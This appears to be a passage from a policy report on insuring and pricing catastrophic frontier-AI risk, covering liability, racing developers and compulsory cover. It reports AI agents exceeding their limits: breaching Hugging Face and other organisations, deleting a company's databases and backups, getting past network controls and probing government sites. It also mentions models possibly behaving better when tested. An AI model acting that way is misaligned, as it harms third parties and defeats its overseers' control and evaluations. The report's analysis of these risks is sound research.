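| How fast the hazard changes | One design can run for decades | Slowly, as the climate warms | New models every few months |
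| Physical limit on the harm | The radioactive material on site | Sea temperature limits wind speed | None known |
| Past events | Three famous accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | About 300 landfalls in the United States since 1851 | No catastrophe, in only a few years of use |
| Does an adversary adapt? | Rarely | No | Yes, in cases of misuse |

Reactor accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on past losses alone. But engineers know how often pumps, valves and generators fail, so they can work out the chance that enough of them fail together to damage the core. A frontier model has no such list of parts with known failure rates.

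Frontier models also change too quickly for old losses to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year insurance policy as at the start.

AI does have one advantage, which is that insurers can test models cheaply, as Trout recommends. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla already tests a model for weaknesses before covering it, but refuses to cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications.

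### How insurers have priced rare disasters

Trout examined how insurers priced nuclear, terrorist, pandemic and cyber losses. He concludes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, and very badly with dangers they had not thought of.

His best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they were assuming a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 a study of actual events at American plants found that the insurers had been closer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also supports the insurers' estimate. American plants had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time was about 70 per cent at the insurers' rate and 2.5 per cent at the government's.

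This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident. Insurers also charge extra for risks they do not understand, which would raise the estimate implied by their premiums even if they had no special insight. Since then, accidents worldwide have been much rarer than one in 400 reactor-years, though plants have also become safer.

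Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to estimate a risk. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Insurers now use models of terrorism risk, which underwriters consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

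Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that cover businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Cyber insurers aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of their premiums in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of premiums that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work. Estimates of the losses from a true cyber catastrophe still range from about $24 billion of insured losses in the United States to $1.1 trillion of economic losses over five years, though much of the gap comes from measuring different things.

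These cases give little evidence that insurers can price the worst losses. Nuclear and cyber insurers limit what they will pay, and many cyber policies exclude catastrophes. A few years of good results are also weak evidence, because a decade can easily pass without a once-in-a-century disaster.

Insurers have at least heard of the danger of AI catastrophe, which by Trout's reasoning should help them price it. But business insurers had also heard of pandemics and were still surprised by how the losses reached them, and the same could happen with AI.

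### The insurance market in late 2026

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the company that drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, one of them removes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation from a business's general liability cover if generative AI was involved. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year, but that few policyholders have been affected so far.

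Some insurers may only want the option to exclude AI. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude it but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Another insurer, Mosaic, gave a reason more relevant to estimating the risk, saying that insurers see the technology as too much of a "black box" (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

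Most existing cover for AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report. Insurers therefore carry risks they have not priced, and they may be too relaxed about them. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

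Policies that do mention AI often cover much less than their headline amount. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. Because the agent was using valid credentials, a policy written for break-ins by outsiders might not have paid.

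The cover available to developers is tiny compared with the possible losses. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is a thousandth of what the firm in the example is worth. The biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Journal that it doesn't exist.

A single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that hit all of its business customers together. If 10,000 insured businesses each lost $1 million, the losses would total $10 billion. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so insurers can't avoid this risk by covering a wider range of customers. Some policies now exclude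 any AI failure that affects many customers at the same time.

When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurers' behaviour supports this warning, although companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings because investors can sue over what they leave out.

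Some industry officials have therefore called for the federal government to cover the largest liabilities. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew their cover, as they did after the September 2001 attacks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build up the insurance market. But if the government provided a backstop, it would have to either estimate the risk that insurers had declined to price or provide the cover for free.

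### The beginnings of a loss record

Most recorded AI losses are the wrong kind for estimating catastrophic risk. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates reported incidents and lawsuits are mostly about intellectual property. The 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents accessed outside systems without permission are more relevant.

| What the agents reached | When | Who disclosed it, and when | Reported harm |
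|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Agents compromised parts of its systems |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Three breaches, with harmful software running on 15 systems |
| US government websites (OpenAI's agents) | Summer | OpenAI, by 25 September | Agents probed the sites |
| An outside chatbot (OpenAI's agent) | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | One unauthorised contact |

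Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. The public learned of the earliest Anthropic breach at least three months after it happened. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

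The government has begun to object to delays in reporting. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, a new White House task force said companies must report incidents involving their models immediately (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The task force threatened consequences but did not specify them.

An insurer could not yet set a premium from this record, because it doesn't show the financial loss from each breach or how many times similar agents ran without causing one. Four breaches in a thousand runs would imply a much higher risk than four in a billion.

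### What near misses can show

Small losses are little help in estimating the risk of much larger ones unless someone knows how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose agents cause five losses of at least $1 million every year. If losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, a $1 trillion loss should happen about once in 200,000 years. If losses ten times larger are only about three times rarer, it should happen about once in 200 years. The expected cost of such a loss is $5 million a year in the first case and $5 billion in the second, and an insurer could not work out which was right from a few years of small incidents.

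Engineers can sometimes do better by studying how close each incident came to disaster. If a reactor loses one cooling system, they can estimate the chance that the others would also have failed. Similarly, investigators could ask what would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face from doing far more damage. If a second safeguard that had passed its tests would have stopped them, the incident was less worrying than if they had no reason to go further.

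The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which is roughly *e⁻ⁿᵖ* when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a catastrophe, *p* could still be as high as about *3/n*, at 95 per cent confidence.

If five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, that gives 20 developer-years of evidence. This rules out only catastrophe rates above about 15 per cent a year for each developer. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years for five developers, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

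Tests can provide far more trials, but the same limit applies. If a model never escapes in 10,000 containment tests, its true escape rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A developer that ran it a million times a day might then see 300 escapes a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

Near misses are much better evidence that a risk is real than of how large it is. One serious accident in 500 reactor-years was enough to cast doubt on an estimate of one in 20,000. Similarly, the breaches of 2026 are strong evidence against any claim that developers could reliably contain their agents, though they are of little use in estimating the chance of a $1 trillion loss.

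### Who should bear a risk that nobody can measure?

Some critics conclude that governments should not try to price the risk at all. Because nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for licensing, independent testing before release and a legal power to halt development, along with liability and financial backstops.

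The article cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". A government could not turn that number into a tax without also knowing the period it covers, the loss in dollars and how much of the danger comes from each developer. A charge based on such guesses would look more precise than it was, and a developer that paid it might feel entitled to take the risk, like the parents who paid to collect their children late.

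The opposite argument is that refusing to set a price leaves the public, who know least about the risk, to bear it while developers pay nothing. Developers know their own models best, and if they had to pay for the harm, they would also have a reason to run experiments and learn more about the risk.

Strict liability also costs developers little if they are right that the danger is small. A $50 billion firm with a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a ruinous disaster would face an expected liability of $50,000 a year. It might still fear that a court would blame it for harm it did not cause, but it would have little reason to object to the expected cost of the disaster itself.

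Even the best-informed party may know very little, which weakens this argument. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's admission that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models. A developer also ignores any loss beyond what it owns, however well it understands the risk. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to prefer strict liability to a tax when the developer could pay for the harm. For larger losses, it is a reason to prefer standards that would be worth their cost across a wide range of estimates of the risk.

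### The data that would settle it

Insurers and governments could find out within a few years whether anyone can estimate the smaller risks. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims in a shared database and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They also suggest a voluntary, anonymous reporting system for less severe ones, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Reports would be useful for pricing only if they included the cost of the incident, the model involved and the safeguards that failed. Developers would also have to report how much their agents ran, so that analysts could calculate an incident rate.

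Lawsuits are unlikely to produce this information because, as Dattani (2026) notes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than investigations by experts. Dattani proposes that a mutual insurer owned by the developers review incidents. But insurers could also discourage reporting. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives because of a safety problem reported under the White House accord. He sees this as a way to enforce the accord, but it would also give executives a reason to avoid learning about problems.

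The most useful experiment would check whether safety tests predict real incidents. Insurers could rate each developer at the start of the year and forecast how many incidents it would have per million hours its agents ran. Insurers would have good grounds for charging the worst-rated developers more if those developers had the highest incident rates. If the ratings predicted nothing, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right to doubt that premiums can reward safety.

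Even accurate forecasts of small incidents would not be enough to estimate the chance of a loss a million times larger. To estimate that, investigators would have to learn how many safeguards stood between each incident and a disaster, and whether a single cause could make them all fail. Developers could begin to find out by switching off their safeguards one at a time in controlled tests and publishing the results, including the failures.

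## Would developers respond? Ability to pay and the pressure of competition

Even if governments and insurers could price the risk correctly, a developer might ignore the price because it couldn't pay, or because it would gain more from beating its rivals than it would save by being careful.

### What a developer could pay

Trout estimates that no company in any industry can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover against damage and liability. In mid-2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could clearly pay a $20 billion claim themselves, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought a claim of that size would probably bankrupt smaller start-ups, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive it if investors gave them more money.

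Both companies have grown since then. When Trout wrote, $20 billion was about ten years of Anthropic's revenue and eighteen months of OpenAI's at the rate it expected for 2025. At the rates reported in August 2026, it was less than four months of Anthropic's revenue and six months of OpenAI's. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

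| Loss | OpenAI or Anthropic | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Six to nine days of revenue | Easily paid |
| $100 billion | Eighteen months to two and a half years of revenue, so probably payable only with new money from investors | Payable, at great cost |
| $5 trillion | Unpayable | Unpayable |

The two start-ups could pay less in damages than their revenue suggests, because they spend so much on computing and staff. Most of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and employees. California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so a bankrupt developer could lose its best people within weeks. Its victims might then collect only a small part of what the company had been worth.

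But a company's incentive to take care depends on what its owners could lose, which may be far more than the victims could collect. If a disaster bankrupted OpenAI, its shareholders would lose the whole $852 billion. In the running example, a strictly liable firm would buy the safeguard if it stood to lose more than $400 billion, and OpenAI's shareholders could lose more than twice that. OpenAI would still take too little care against a $5 trillion loss, because its shareholders could lose only about a sixth of that.

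Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages) was not the main problem with the largest developers' incentives. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but the events of 2026 offer some support for it. If a lack of assets had been the main problem, OpenAI and Anthropic should have become much more careful as their value grew. Their agents still broke into other companies' systems, although the agents had also become far more capable.

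### Texas drillers and leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence that financial requirements change conduct comes from much smaller companies. A small oil producer in Texas could once drill carelessly, go bankrupt and leave the state with the pollution. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based each producer's premium on its finances and safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

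*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small producers did much less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. An earlier version of the study found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut their oil production by about 5 per cent on average.

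Underground fuel tanks, such as those at petrol stations, provide a second test. Federal rules from 1988 required their owners to carry at least $1 million of cover for each leak or join a state fund offering similar protection, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. Private insurers usually charged more for riskier tanks, but state funds rarely did. When Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, owners there had to buy private insurance.

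Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of records from individual sites to measure the effect of such a switch. They estimate that it reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years and saved more than $400 million. Owners closed or replaced their most leak-prone tanks to lower their premiums.

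Fines and safety rules had worked less well on these owners. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains that small firms could escape a fine by going bankrupt. Firms also ignored safety rules when the regulator had too few staff to check every firm.

These results show that compulsory cover can make a judgment-proof company more careful, but fuel tanks were unusually easy to insure. The leaks prevented would have cost about $130,000 each on average, so a $1 million policy could pay for a typical one in full. A $2 billion policy would pay for only 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion AI disaster. Insurers could also find out a tank's age and material, and knew which kinds leaked, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models.

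The improvement in Texas came partly from moving production to larger companies. This would be less reassuring in AI, where the largest companies train the most capable models. Drillers and petrol stations were also not racing their competitors. A driller who stopped for a month to repair a well would sell the oil a month later at the market price, whereas an AI developer that stopped for a month might lose its customers to a rival.

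A similar study of frontier developers would be difficult because there are so few of them. An insurance requirement that covered only some of the thousands of businesses running AI agents would allow a much better comparison. It would show whether insurance prevents ordinary accidents, but probably not whether it prevents catastrophes.

### When the prize is larger than the price

Suppose three equally matched developers compete each year to produce the leading model, and the winner earns an extra $12 billion. Each is otherwise like the firm in the running example and pays an accurate risk tax. The $200 million safeguard now also delays a developer's model by a month. If its rivals do not delay theirs, the developer's chance of winning falls by five percentage points, which costs it $600 million on average.

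| Yearly effect on a developer that adopts the safeguard | It adopts alone | All three adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in tax and expected liability | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $200 million | $200 million |
| Lost chance of winning | $600 million | None |
| Result | Loss of $300 million | Gain of $300 million |

No developer adopts the safeguard alone, even though the tax equals the expected harm. The $600 million is a loss to the developer but not to society, because one of its rivals wins the prize instead. To make a developer act alone, the government would have to set the tax at more than 1.6 times the expected harm. Alternatively, it could require all three developers to adopt the safeguard, which would leave each better off than if none did.

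Gan separates these two pressures in his model of three racing developers. A catastrophe would cost all three everything they hoped to earn, but each considers only its own third of that loss. Each also wants the prize for finishing first. Gan starts from an assumed 75 or 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, then calculates the chance when he removes one pressure or both. The figures in the last column for the two middle rows follow from the percentages he reports.

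| What the developers face | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 75 per cent | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pressures | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Each counts all the danger its own work adds | 33 per cent | about 8 per cent |
| No prize for arriving first | 12 per cent | about 10 per cent |
| One rule limits how much computing power each can use to improve its models | 6 per cent | about 4 per cent |

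An ideal charge would correspond to the second row, because it would make each developer take into account all the danger it adds. In this model, the race weakens the charge's effect but does not cancel it. The charge achieves about 60 per cent of what the common rule does in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, though none of these figures is a forecast. Gan counts only what the developers themselves would lose, so a charge that included the public's losses would slow them further.

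Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about relying on developers' fear of a shared disaster. In his model, two developers decide when to release a very powerful system. A developer that waits will suffer the same catastrophe if its rival's system fails. Because the possible loss is the same whether it waits or not, the size of that loss doesn't affect its decision. Both may race even though each expects to lose by racing.

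Liability changes this calculation because only the developer that releases the system has to pay. Tan finds that the liability would have to be twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, which is the combined loss of both. Making the winner share its prize would also work, because a developer would then lose less by coming second.

A company ruined by the catastrophe could not pay twice what it had lost. Tan answers that a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough to leave it solvent and facing a lawsuit. That gives it some reason to take care, up to the value of what it owns. Tan's result also depends on the rival being about to release something just as dangerous. If the rival is a year behind, waiting does make a disaster less likely in the meantime.

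Trout points out that start-ups have a further reason to hurry, because they lose money while they grow and have to keep impressing investors to survive. Their managers may worry more about falling behind this year than about a disaster that might never happen. Trout thinks insurers could help because they have no stake in which developer wins. An insurer that covered every developer could demand the same safeguard from all of them. That would produce the result in the right-hand column of the first table.

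### More competitors or fewer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

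Adding competitors makes each developer put a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Gan finds the same pattern, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the developers themselves once there are more than a certain number of competitors. They continue to race because dropping out would not protect them from a disaster that a rival caused.

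Extra resources always bring AGI closer. When the number of competitors is below the same cutoff, developers also use them to make AGI safer, but above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring fewer competitors, with enough support for those that remain to work on both safety and capability.

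Mergers, limits on resources and binding promises to go slowly can help in some versions of the model. So can a publicly funded developer that puts safety first, because private competitors become more cautious in response. Developers in the model might also sincerely ask for regulation, because each would prefer a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

Compulsory insurance could unintentionally reduce the number of competitors, as it did among Texas drillers. The race might then become safer, but customers would have less choice and a few companies would have more power. These results are theoretical, but developers' own records could help test them. The models predict that developers will cut safety testing short when a new rival appears or an existing one is about to launch.

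### Liability that shrinks the market

Competition can also improve safety, for example when customers can leave a developer whose model makes mistakes. Tsoy finds a similar effect among businesses that build products on the same AI model. They generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each is trying to take customers from the others.

Tsoy also finds that making the developer liable has two opposite effects on safety. Suppose businesses use a model for 100 million tasks a year, and accidents that better training could prevent cost an average of $1 a task. Preventing them is worth $100 million a year. If a new liability then costs the developer another 50 cents a task, the developer raises its price and use falls to 90 million tasks.

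| Could better training prevent the harm behind the new liability? | Value of preventing accidents |
|---|---|
| Yes | 90 million × $1.50 = $135 million |
| No | 90 million × $1 = $90 million |

In the first case the developer has more reason to invest in safety than before. In the second it has less, because it pays for harm it cannot prevent and must spread the cost of training over fewer users.

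In the model, neither profits nor safety change if the law only moves existing liability from the businesses to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the damages, and the businesses pay higher fees instead of damages. Safety could improve if the developer had to pay for harm to strangers that nobody paid for before, because that liability would be new. But the model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that accident costs fall steadily as developers collect more training data. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether developers facing new liability spend more on safety or just raise their prices.

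### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more dangerous models if its safeguards were not good enough. It dropped this promise in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others continued. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard to achieve without the rest of the industry's cooperation. It replaced its old promise with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

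Gan's model supports only part of this argument. If one of his three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals also slow down, but much less, cutting the share of computing power they spend on improving their models from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. Slowing down alone is therefore costly and fairly ineffective, but it does not increase the danger. However, Gan assumes that all three developers are equally careful, whereas Anthropic argued that its rivals might be less careful than it was.

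The change is good evidence that competition can override a voluntary promise, even at a company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. It is weaker evidence about how developers would respond to taxes or liability, since Anthropic would have paid no fine for breaking its promise. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that promises can slow rivals only if they are credible, but a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

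OpenAI's behaviour later in the year is evidence of the opposite. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got past network controls, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved a model planned for public release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not deter developers from racing, but these decisions suggest that an incident short of a catastrophe can slow at least one developer for a while. Its rivals' response, whether they also slowed down or used the time to catch up, would be better evidence of how strong the competitive pressure is.

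### Expecting a rescue

A company's owners have less to fear from a disaster if they expect the government to rescue them. Halving a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of ruin is worth $426 million a year to the owners of an $852 billion company, but only $170 million if they think there is a 60 per cent chance of a full rescue. They would then refuse the $200 million safeguard. Governments might feel they had to rescue a developer if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on its models.

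The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that lenders' expectation of a government rescue had been worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks, because it let them borrow more cheaply. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for AI chips, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. But a government that rules out a bailout before a crisis can easily change its mind once the crisis comes.

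A government can keep a company running without rescuing its owners. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, public money kept its factories open, but the existing shareholders lost almost everything. A law could require the same for AI developers, so that customers kept their service and shareholders still bore the loss. If lenders charged a developer much less interest than similarly indebted companies in other industries, they might be counting on a government rescue. Shareholders might still expect to lose their money, so low interest rates alone would not prove that they felt protected.

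### Rivals abroad and open models

A national tax or safety rule may not cover every competitor. If one of the three developers in the example were abroad and not covered, the other two could still lose the prize to that developer by delaying. Each would lose less than if it alone had delayed, but perhaps enough to lobby against the rule.

A government with a large market has some influence over foreign developers, because it can refuse access to any that will not carry insurance or pay the tax. It has no such influence over a developer that does not want customers there. The European Union's carbon charge on imports similarly makes importers of steel and cement pay for emissions in other countries. Governments could learn how much influence they have by recording which foreign developers comply with new rules and which withdraw.

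Developers that publish their model weights are even harder to charge. They may earn nothing from the people who download a model, so a tax or insurance requirement would have to apply before publication. Tsoy finds that an open model used by businesses generally gets less safety training in total, because it does not get the extra training that a developer would otherwise provide.

Openness could also reduce the pressure to race. If every developer in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He acknowledges that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. His model covers loss of control of AI, so it leaves out criminals who might misuse published models. Incident reports would show how serious that danger is if they recorded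 whether an attacker had used an open model and whether someone had removed its safeguards.

### Victims in other countries

Governments may also undercharge their own developers for harm to foreigners. Suppose only a fifth of the $1 trillion loss in the running example fell in the developer's own country. A government that considered only this $200 billion would charge a tax of $150 million a year, for the part above the firm's $50 billion. The safeguard would save the firm $100 million ($75 million in tax and $25 million in expected liability), so the firm would not spend $200 million on it.

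Foreign victims can try to sue, but they may struggle to find a court that will hear the case and can make the developer pay. After the Chernobyl accident spread radiation across Europe in 1986, the Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries, and it had signed no treaty that required it to.

Satellites are an exception. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground in another country, however careful the launch was. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar treaty for AI would give each government a financial reason to charge its own developers for the harm they might do abroad. But countries can identify a satellite's owner far more easily than they could trace an attack to an AI model that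 thousands of people had copied.
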